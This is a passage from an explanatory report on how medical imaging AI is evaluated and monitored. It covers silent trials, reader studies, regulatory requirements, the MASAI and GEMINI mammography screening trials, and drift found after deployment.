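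Another miss was a badly displaced fracture, which a person would normally find easy to spot. Heatmaps suggested that the network focused on the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck, where the broken pieces happened to form a plausible curve. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues caution that a single error can't confirm this explanation.

The audit found a subclass that the radiologist's schema had omitted, but it could do less about missing cases. The developers had excluded 18,981 of the 69,344 Adelaide hips (27%) because they contained metal implants, and the team had no data on patients' race or ethnicity. An audit reveals such omissions, but correcting them requires collecting the missing cases.

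### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the system on live data and hides the output from the staff treating the patients. Researchers later compare the stored outputs with what happened to the patients. The system has to handle every case that arrives, including blurred images and incomplete records that a developer might have left out of a test set.

*The silent trial*, a paper from 2022, describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found differences in the infants' ages, in which kidney was blocked and in the format of the images. After they corrected for these, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two independent silent datasets. Independent datasets matter because a model can easily appear fixed when researchers retest it on the cases they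 used to fix it.

The silent trial revealed the problem with the image format before doctors received any of the model's advice. A list of kidney diseases would not have included image format.

More recently, hospitals have fitted silent trials into ordinary work. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. It ran silently on 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024, and the researchers grouped the results by month, which makes a gradual decline in performance easier to see. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation in "shadow mode", another name for a silent trial. Because the software could not affect patients, the hospital's governance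 team could approve the work as a service evaluation. The findings helped to set up the software and prepare its safety documents.

A silent trial covers the patients who happen to arrive. If a condition affects 1 in 1,000 patients, there is a 35% chance that a trial with 1,052 admissions will include none of them. Silent trials are good at revealing common local differences, such as an unfamiliar scanner, but they won't supply enough cases of a rare cancer.

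Technical failures are easier to find. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using the silent phase to check for missing data and delays, and to count how often the model is run on patients it was not built for. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds that researchers should test the model on difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal, before its output reaches clinicians.

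The true diagnosis can be hard to establish. If a system flags a cancer that the doctor missed, the hospital's records will list the patient as healthy, and the system's correct answer will look like a false alarm until the cancer is diagnosed. Experts can review the disagreements, but if they do so promptly and find a cancer, they have to tell the patient's doctor, and the trial is no longer entirely silent. Postponing the review avoids this but delays the patient's diagnosis.

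Silent trials also provide a fairer comparison with doctors. The doctors are treating real patients, with the usual disease prevalence and interruptions, and the hidden output can't influence them. Researchers can therefore compare the system with doctors' unaided performance at work, which avoids the laboratory effect on the doctors' results.

Silent trials can't measure automation bias, because doctors don't see the software's output. Hiding the output protects patients from this bias during the trial, but the hospital doesn't learn how doctors will respond once they can see it. In the notation used earlier, a silent trial can estimate a, the system's accuracy, and b, the accuracy of doctors alone, but not r or w, their accuracy when shown correct or incorrect advice.

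Silent evaluation is also not yet standardised, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals introduce and supervise AI. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) presents a collaboration on silent trials and argues for evaluating AI locally. Until there is a standard, a hospital should ask what a vendor's "silent trial" measured before relying on it.

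### Reader studies that resemble work

To measure automation bias before release, researchers have to show doctors wrong outputs. The best source is the system's own mistakes from subset tests, audits and silent trials, since invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Researchers could then run the study in four steps:

1. They choose a subset of concern and collect cases that the system got right and wrong, along with disease-free cases.
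2. They assign the cases at random, so that half the readers see a given case with the system's output and the other half see it without.
3. They give the readers the patient's history and earlier images, a realistic workload and a time limit.
4. They calculate r, w and b for the subset.

The second step avoids the fixed order of Taib's experiment, in which the reading with AI always came second.

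Suppose doctors working alone find 80% of cases of an aggressive cancer. With the system, they find 90% of the cases it gets right and 50% of the cases it gets wrong. The system then helps only if it is right on more than (80 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 75%, of cases. If it is right on 70% in the subset test, doctors using it would find 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78% of cases, slightly fewer than they find alone. Neither the subset test nor a reader study without wrong outputs would reveal this.

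Such a study needs many different errors. If 20 readers each assess 20 cases that the system got wrong, there are 400 readings, but readings of the same case tend to agree. The adjustment for pooled hospitals works here too, with cases in place of hospitals. If 20% of the variation comes from differences between cases, the 400 readings are worth about 83 independent ones, and the estimate of w has a margin of about 11 percentage points. With 40 cases and ten readers, the total is the same but the margin falls to about 8. (Differences between readers would widen both.)

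Realistic prevalence is much harder to arrange. If 0.5% of women have cancer and the system misses 10% of cancers, a reader would have to read 40,000 mammograms to see 20 missed cancers. That would take nearly seven years at 6,000 mammograms a year. Researchers therefore have to compromise. They could use a set of 1,600 mammograms containing 80 cancers, 20 of them missed by the system. The prevalence would be 5%, which is ten times the assumed rate but far below the 50% used in many experiments.

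The readers would also know they were in a study, which could change the results in either direction. Some might distrust the software because they suspect a trick, which would make w too high. Others might accept its answers more readily because no patient would be harmed. The study is therefore better for comparing two versions of a display than for predicting how many cancers a hospital will miss.

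Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing old mammograms into a hospital's daily work. Researchers could do the same with old cases that an AI system gets wrong, without putting the original patients at risk. But the system would already have to be in use in the clinic, or the few cases with AI output would stand out.

*Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, a survey of decision-support studies, argues that the best predictor of a tool's success in practice is whether people have to respond to it during the evaluation. It also treats realism as a matter of degree. A reader study with planted errors does require people to respond to the tool, and it can be made more realistic, but it cannot show what doctors do when a patient is waiting.

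### Small live evaluations

The next step is to let a few clinicians use the system on real patients under close supervision. This is a clinical test, because the output affects care, but it can come before general release. DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for such early studies. According to *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026), the guideline emphasises the setting, the participants, how the system fits into their work, how they interact with it and who oversees safety.

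The group that developed the guideline explained its purpose in a letter to Nature Medicine. According to HealthExec, the group argued that nobody can assume users will follow an algorithm's recommendations, and that going straight to a large trial would expose many patients to an unknown risk. The group compared the early studies with the first phases of drug testing.

Researchers can watch whether clinicians read the output, how often they override it and whether it slows them down. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends testing for automation bias and alert fatigue before a pilot, and requiring explicit human approval and a tested fallback during it.

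Small studies can't rule out rare harm. If a study of 200 patients has no serious incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the rule of three. If the system is wrong for 10% of those patients, clinicians will see only 20 wrong outputs, spread across all subclasses. That may be enough to reveal a badly designed alert, but it is too few to estimate w reliably for an aggressive cancer.

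### What regulators ask for

American rules require much less. Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, for devices similar to one already on sale, or the De Novo route, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Ardic and Dinc report that the FDA expects a clear intended use, adequate labelling, and evidence of safety and effectiveness for the intended patients and setting. Developers can agree with the FDA in advance on the limits of later updates. Ardic and Dinc's summary of the requirements does not include an algorithmic audit, a silent trial or a study with planted errors.

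FDA guidance specific to image-analysis software adds standalone tests, results for important cohorts and, for some products, reader studies. In 2021, Oakden-Rayner called the agency's general position pragmatic because it let companies sell low- and medium-risk systems without randomised trials if they monitored them afterwards.

The three-site validation in the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance would raise the standard somewhat, but Baser still described the document as a draft in 2026. Testing at more sites would help with missing subclasses and might have exposed the shift in the hip-fracture threshold, but it would not show how doctors respond to wrong advice. FDA guidance also only makes recommendations, so a developer may propose another way to meet the legal requirements.

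Published evidence varies widely even among similar products. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists the strongest published study of each AI product for eye images in Europe, Australia and America. For 15 of those products, the results were:

| Strongest published evidence | Products |
|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 1 |
| Prospective interventional study | 2 |
| Study after deployment | 1 |
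| Silent trial | 2 |
| Other prospective observational study | 4 |
| Retrospective study only | 4 |
| None found | 1 |

A third of these eye imaging products had no published evidence beyond stored data. The count does not cover unpublished studies that regulators may have seen, or results in subgroups, and eye imaging may not be typical of medical AI. Still, most of these products had some prospective testing, so such testing is feasible.

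The methods reach different gaps:

| Method | Unrecognised subclasses | Subclasses missing from the data | Laboratory effect | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset testing | No | Reveals gaps in the schema but does not fill them | No | No |
| Algorithmic audit | Yes, if the errors share a pattern that someone notices | Identifies exclusions but does not supply cases | No | Lists it as a risk |
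| Silent trial | Supplies new errors to examine | Covers common local cases, but few rare ones | Measures unaided doctors at work | No |
| Realistic reader study with planted errors | No | No | Reduces it | Measures it for known kinds of error |
| Small live evaluation | Only by luck | Adds few cases | Largely avoids it | Observes it, but with few wrong outputs |

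## Clinical trials and monitoring in use

In a small live evaluation, clinicians see only a few of a system's mistakes. A randomised trial can cover tens of thousands of patients and compare them with similar patients whose doctors worked without the system. But the software, scanners and patients keep changing after a trial ends, so hospitals also have to monitor how the system performs in daily use.

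### Why a randomised trial includes all four gaps

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to care with or without AI. If the trial is large, both groups will contain nearly the same mixture of disease, including subclasses that nobody has recognised or that were missing from the developer's test data, provided they occur at the trial's sites. The doctors are doing their ordinary work at the ordinary prevalence, and their mistakes harm real patients. They also see the AI's output, so any automation bias affects the trial's result.

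In the notation used earlier, a trial estimates

change in sensitivity = sum over all subclasses i of pᵢ × [aᵢrᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)wᵢ − bᵢ]

where pᵢ is the subclass's share of the diseased cases, the first two terms in brackets add up to the doctors' accuracy with the AI, and bᵢ is their accuracy without it. Researchers get the total without measuring any of the terms or even knowing what the subclasses are. But the total is again a weighted average, so a gain on common cancers can conceal a loss on a rare one.

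The trial also needs an outcome that reveals cases both the AI and the clinicians missed. In breast screening, this is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. If the AI and the radiologist both miss a growing tumour, it may later be counted as an interval cancer, whatever its subclass.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial mentioned earlier, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), took place at four sites in the southwest of the country. Topol describes it in *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I* as the largest randomised trial of AI in medicine. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

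In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also highlighted suspicious areas. Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the interval cancers:

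| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings than screening without it. False positives barely rose, with 772 recalls in the AI group and 765 in the other group turning out not to be cancer. The size of the trial mattered, because an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which Sánchez reviews, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

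The result for interval cancers is weaker than some of the coverage suggests. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set a margin of 20% before the trial, so they could conclude that AI-supported screening was not worse by that much, but not that it was better. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) highlights a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers, but the difference was between 75 and 89 cases, which could easily be due to chance. So could the difference in more aggressive tumour types (43 against 59).

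The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the group screened with AI and 93 in the group screened without it. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers, so it was 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% with AI and 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8% without.

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, the drop in later cancers would have been much larger. Most would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, and the extra invasive cancers were mainly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Finding these one screening round earlier could well save lives. Topol thinks that connection is not hard to make, but MASAI has not reported data on deaths.

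### Other prospective studies

In the GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) tried a different arrangement on 10,889 women in Aberdeen. Two people read each mammogram without seeing the AI's output. If they did not recall a woman whom the AI would have recalled, her images went to a further human review. This happened 1,345 times. The reviewers recalled 55 of these women, and 11 had cancer, in addition to the 106 cancers that routine reading had found.

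The readers had already decided, so the absence of an AI alarm could not lead them to overlook anything. This is close to the enforced version of "read first, then look at the AI", although different readers usually had to act on the alarm. Arbitrators had already reviewed and dismissed four of the 11 cancers.

The study also projected up to 31% less reading, but that figure comes from a simulation in which the AI replaced the second reader on examinations that it and the first reader both considered normal. The simulation assumes that readers would behave the same way if they knew nobody would check them. A login that timed out after 30 minutes also kept 4,992 women's images from reaching the AI, and the software rejected another 1,260 examinations as outside its intended use. Fewer than two thirds of the 17,421 women who attended contributed to the results.

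Google's work in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), often mentioned alongside these studies, did not change any woman's care. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first ran the system on stored mammograms of 115,973 women. It found 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader, with slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). Both sensitivities look low because the team counted cancers found up to 39 months later. The system then ran silently at 12 London screening sites.

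A companion paper, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested a process in which people settle disagreements between a human reader and the AI. According to Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 old cases. The process with AI was no worse overall than two human readers and needed 46% fewer readings. But part of the AI's advantage was lost in arbitration, where readers wrongly overruled it on 93 cancers, most of them hard to see.

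Larger studies without randomisation have found results similar to MASAI's. Topol cites a German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which found a 17.6% higher detection rate among 260,739 women screened with AI than among 201,079 screened without it. He also cites an American comparison of more than 570,000 women, in which the gain was 21.6%. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) described an earlier Hungarian rollout and reported that an AI acting as an extra reader could detect an additional 0.7 to 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women. The cancers are real, but the groups in such studies may differ in ways that nobody adjusted for, as in the early studies of computer-aided detection (CAD).

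### Why these systems did better than CAD

The obvious reason is fewer false prompts. At best, CAD helped find one extra cancer for every 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. In GEMINI, the reviewers looked at about 120 false alarms for each extra cancer. The gap is more than tenfold, though the comparison is rough because GEMINI counted women rather than marks and left out alarms on women the readers recalled anyway.

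The newer systems are also used differently. CAD gave the same radiologist more to look at, whereas a top score in MASAI brought in a second radiologist and an alarm in GEMINI triggered a fresh review. A hospital can rely on these extra reviews more than on one busy radiologist to believe a mark. However, MASAI tested the score, the highlighting and the new division of work together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A clinic that buys the same program but uses only the highlighting can't assume it will get the same result.

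### What does not carry over to single reading

In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so American clinics could not get most of MASAI's labour saving, which came from dropping the second reader. Topol suggests that AI could instead take over the very low-risk scans, but the Swedish researchers tested a different use.

The effect on detection is harder to predict. If one reader with AI does better than two without it, it is plausible that one reader with AI also does better than one alone. But the British CAD trial of 2008, in which one reader with CAD matched two readers, supported the same inference about CAD, and studies of American practice then found no benefit. American radiologists also recall far more women. In Lehman's study they wrongly called about 8% of healthy women abnormal, compared with 1.5% in MASAI. An AI prompt may add less for a reader who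 already recalls so many women.

A randomised trial with 400,000 American women, called PRISM, is using Transpara and should help to settle the matter.

### What a trial leaves open

A trial as large as MASAI can miss a fall in detection of a rare cancer subclass. Suppose an aggressive type makes up 5% of cancers. MASAI would have had about 20 cases of it in each group. If standard reading had found 16 and AI-supported reading 12, the researchers could not have distinguished the difference from chance, and the 76 extra cancers of other types found with AI would have hidden it in the total. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of these cases found takes about 80 cases per group, or roughly 480,000 women in total, more than four times as many as MASAI had.

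Clinical trials can measure performance in common subgroups. The rise in sensitivity in MASAI was consistent across age and breast density, and Hall reports 71.1% with AI against 60% without it in extremely dense breasts, where tumours are hardest to see. But even very large datasets can contain few cancers in smaller subgroups. Google's stored set of almost 116,000 women included only 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring performance in a subgroup to within 5 percentage points takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, while MASAI's entire control group had 262.

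The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* estimates an average AUC of about 0.89 for mammography systems working alone, but the AUC in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. Neither the year of publication nor the study design explains the spread. According to the review, the randomised evidence of increased detection comes from one trial of one system in one country.

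MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, but the company had version 2.1 by the time the interval cancer results were available. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the two. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score did not improve (44.5% against 45.0%). The update therefore seems safer to use as MASAI did, because fewer detectable cancers would go to a single reader, but there is no sign that it detects more of the cancers that radiologists miss. Nobody has repeated the trial with the newer version to find out how radiologists respond to it.

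### The case for and against mandatory trials

Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon argued that no regulator was seriously considering drug-style trials for AI before marketing approval, and that there was no path from the existing system to one that required them. They feared that regulators would consider trials only after a disaster.

The numbers support them on feasibility. Baser counts 1,614 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by September 2026, including 335 in 2025. If each of those 335 needed a trial the size of MASAI, developers would have to recruit more than 35 million people for one year's products. Far smaller trials would be enough for most devices, because few diseases are as rare as cancer in a screening programme. Time is a harder constraint. MASAI took nearly five years from enrolling its first woman in April 2021 to publishing its main result in January 2026, which is longer than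 many software versions last.

The reply is that some uses are too dangerous for anything less, and Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon make the same exception for what they call risk-critical systems. They don't define the category in detail, but a system surely belongs in it if a missed case can kill and no person checks its negative results. A tool that measures a known tumour doesn't belong in it, because a radiologist can verify the measurement at a glance.

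Trials can also cost less than the objection assumes. The NHS has started inviting women to a trial of AI-assisted breast screening that will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. It costs £10 million, or about £14 per woman. The women are coming for screening anyway and the programme already records who gets cancer, so the researchers need little new infrastructure. A hospital group that plans to install a system at all its sites could similarly draw lots to decide which sites get it first, then compare the early sites with the late ones.

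Topol raises the opposite worry, that the benefit of AI in mammography is now so clear that a control group without it might be unethical. His argument is reasonable for the reading arrangement that MASAI tested, used in a similar programme, but much weaker for another product or a single-reader clinic. A sensible rule would require a trial for a new high-risk use and smaller studies when a developer changes the software or moves it to a similar setting, though someone would still have to decide which changes are small enough for a smaller study.

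### How monitoring works

Monitoring follows the system after release, on every patient it handles. A hospital has five things to do.

1. **Record the outputs.** For each case, the hospital stores the score, the software version, the threshold and the scanner, along with what the doctor decided before and after seeing the output. It should also log the cases the AI never received. In GEMINI that was more than a quarter of them.
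2. **Obtain the true diagnosis** from a biopsy, a cancer registry or a later visit.
3. **Compare by subclass.** Staff calculate sensitivity and false alarms for each subset of concern. For systems that predict a risk, Ardic and Dinc also recommend the ratio of observed to expected events. If a model predicts 50 heart attacks in a group and 80 occur, the ratio is 1.6 and the model is underestimating the danger.
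4. **Investigate.** Experts review the errors, starting with the known subsets of concern. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon suggest that a cluster of errors that fits no existing subclass should go back into the schema, so that other developers have to test for it.
5. **Act.** Besides the remedies open to it after an audit, the hospital can have the threshold changed or call patients back. Ardic and Dinc advise linking each measurement to an action in advance, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

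Google's silent run at the London sites illustrates the first and last steps. The team had decided that the AI's recall rate should be at most 2 percentage points above the first human reader's. After about two weeks, the AI was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the human readers. After the team raised the threshold, the AI's rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, which met the limit, but only to 10% at the second, which did not.

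They could react that fast because the recall rate can be measured without knowing who has cancer. The first period had more than 400 AI recalls, while the entire study had 73 cancers.

### Why the truth is hard to get

A false alarm usually comes to light within weeks, but a miss can take years. British women come for screening every three years, so de Vries and colleagues published their GEMINI results before the final count of interval cancers was available. By the time a hospital has such figures, it may have replaced the system they describe. Hospitals never learn of some outcomes because patients move away or go to another hospital. Kelly and colleagues found that local databases could be missing interval cancers, and had to add known cases to match the national rate.

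Doctors also investigate mainly the patients the AI flagged, which can inflate its measured sensitivity. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and the AI flags 70 of them. Doctors investigate all 70 and confirm the disease, but only 5 of the 30 missed patients are diagnosed during the monitoring period. The hospital would then calculate a sensitivity of 93% (70 of 75 known cases), when the true figure is 70%. Worse follow-up of the missed patients would inflate the estimate further.

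A hospital can counter this by investigating a random sample of the patients whom the AI cleared. But if one cleared patient in 1,000 has the disease, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about one case. Linking the records to a cancer registry, where one exists, is far more efficient.

Treatment can also make a model look less accurate than it is, mostly when the model predicts future illness. For example, a sepsis model might flag 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. If doctors give antibiotics early and prevent 20 of those cases, the records show 20 correct alerts instead of 40, and the model appears half as precise as it was. The more cases doctors prevent, the less precise it appears. If the developer retrains the model on these records, it may learn that such patients are at low risk. This affects cancer detection less because a biopsy normally confirms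 or rules out the disease before treatment begins.

### Why one hospital is too small

If a subclass occurs once in 2,000 examinations, a hospital that reads 20,000 a year sees ten cases. A system that finds 60% of them misses four.

Four misses in a year average one every three months, scattered among the hospital's other errors, and some won't be discovered until the following year. Even if someone collected all ten cases, the 95% interval for the sensitivity would run from 31% to 83%, which is too wide for the hospital to tell a dangerous system from a fairly good one.

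| | Cases a year | Missed at 60% sensitivity | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | 10 | 4 | 31% to 83% |
| Ten hospitals | 100 | 40 | 50% to 69% |
| 100 hospitals | 1,000 | 400 | 57% to 63% |

With 100 hospitals, a single month's cases would be enough to rule out a sensitivity of 80%, once the diagnoses were available. Pooling cases also helps auditors find subclasses that nobody has named, because an auditor who looks at 400 missed cases may notice a shared feature that would not be apparent from four.

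But the hospitals must all run the same product. If the 100 hospitals use ten different systems in equal numbers, each system has only 100 cases and the middle row applies. They must also use the same labels and record which hospital each case came from, because pooling can hide a problem at one site. A national programme is well placed to do this. Gulf News' *UK launches major trial to test AI in breast cancer screening* reports that English breast screening performs about 2.1 million examinations a year. At that volume, it would encounter about 1,050 cases of such a subclass annually.

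### What monitoring has found so far

The clearest finding is drift, a change in performance after the developer has set up the system. Google's team set its London thresholds using mammograms from about 2016 and applied those thresholds in 2023. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer model of scanner, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor from the same manufacturer. By 2023 the newer model was more common. Recalls doubled while the AUC stayed at 0.98, so anyone monitoring only the AUC would have missed the change.

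The human readers had also drifted. They had become more specific over the years, particularly at one of the two services, which widened the gap between them and the AI. De Vries and colleagues saw a smaller change in Aberdeen, where the AI recalled 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. The vendor had recommended recalibrating the system before GEMINI started, but there was no time. De Vries and colleagues froze all updates to the mammography machines during the trial because they knew that updates could affect the AI, but an ordinary clinic can hardly do this for years.

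Drift in sensitivity is much harder to catch. Kelly and colleagues concluded that two months of data from two services were not enough even to check fairness between groups of women conclusively. The mix of patients also varied considerably from week to week.

Shared registries could supply the numbers. The American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI, which collects AI results from radiology practices and compares them with the radiologists' reports. Using reports avoids the long wait for a diagnosis, but the reports can be wrong. If the AI and the radiologist both miss a cancer, the registry counts it as agreement. Automation bias makes this worse, since a radiologist who follows the AI's mistakes will agree with it more often. Such a registry is good at spotting a sudden change at one site but poor at finding a subclass that both the AI and radiologists miss.

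Reports of harm can also miss errors that staff don't attribute to the software. American manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed. Staff will recognise a program that crashes or attaches a result to the wrong patient, but when a cancer turns up a year after a clear mammogram, they are more likely to blame the radiologist or bad luck than the software for missing it. A short list of reports is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe. Recalls depend on the same reports and on the manufacturer's own checks, and in the US a recall may be only a software correction.

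### What regulators require after release

In the United States, the FDA expects manufacturers to keep collecting data on performance in use, such as complaints and safety data. Manufacturers that agree on updates in advance must also say how they will test each change and, according to Ardic and Dinc, how the updates connect to monitoring. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift, but this request created no new duty.

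European law requires more on paper. The Medical Devices Regulation requires continuous surveillance of every device on the market and, where appropriate, further clinical studies in proportion to the risk. The AI Act adds record-keeping and risk-management duties, which manufacturers can include in the same process. Hospitals that use high-risk systems will also have to monitor them once the Act's postponed rules for medical devices apply. In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to collect data more actively on their devices in use and to report serious incidents sooner.

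Most of these duties fall on the manufacturer, who often doesn't know what happened to the patient. Hospitals and cancer registries record the diagnosis, but a hospital has data only on its own patients, and a registry has no record of the AI's output. Steps 2 and 3 of monitoring need both the output and the diagnosis for the same patient, and a complaint system will not link them.
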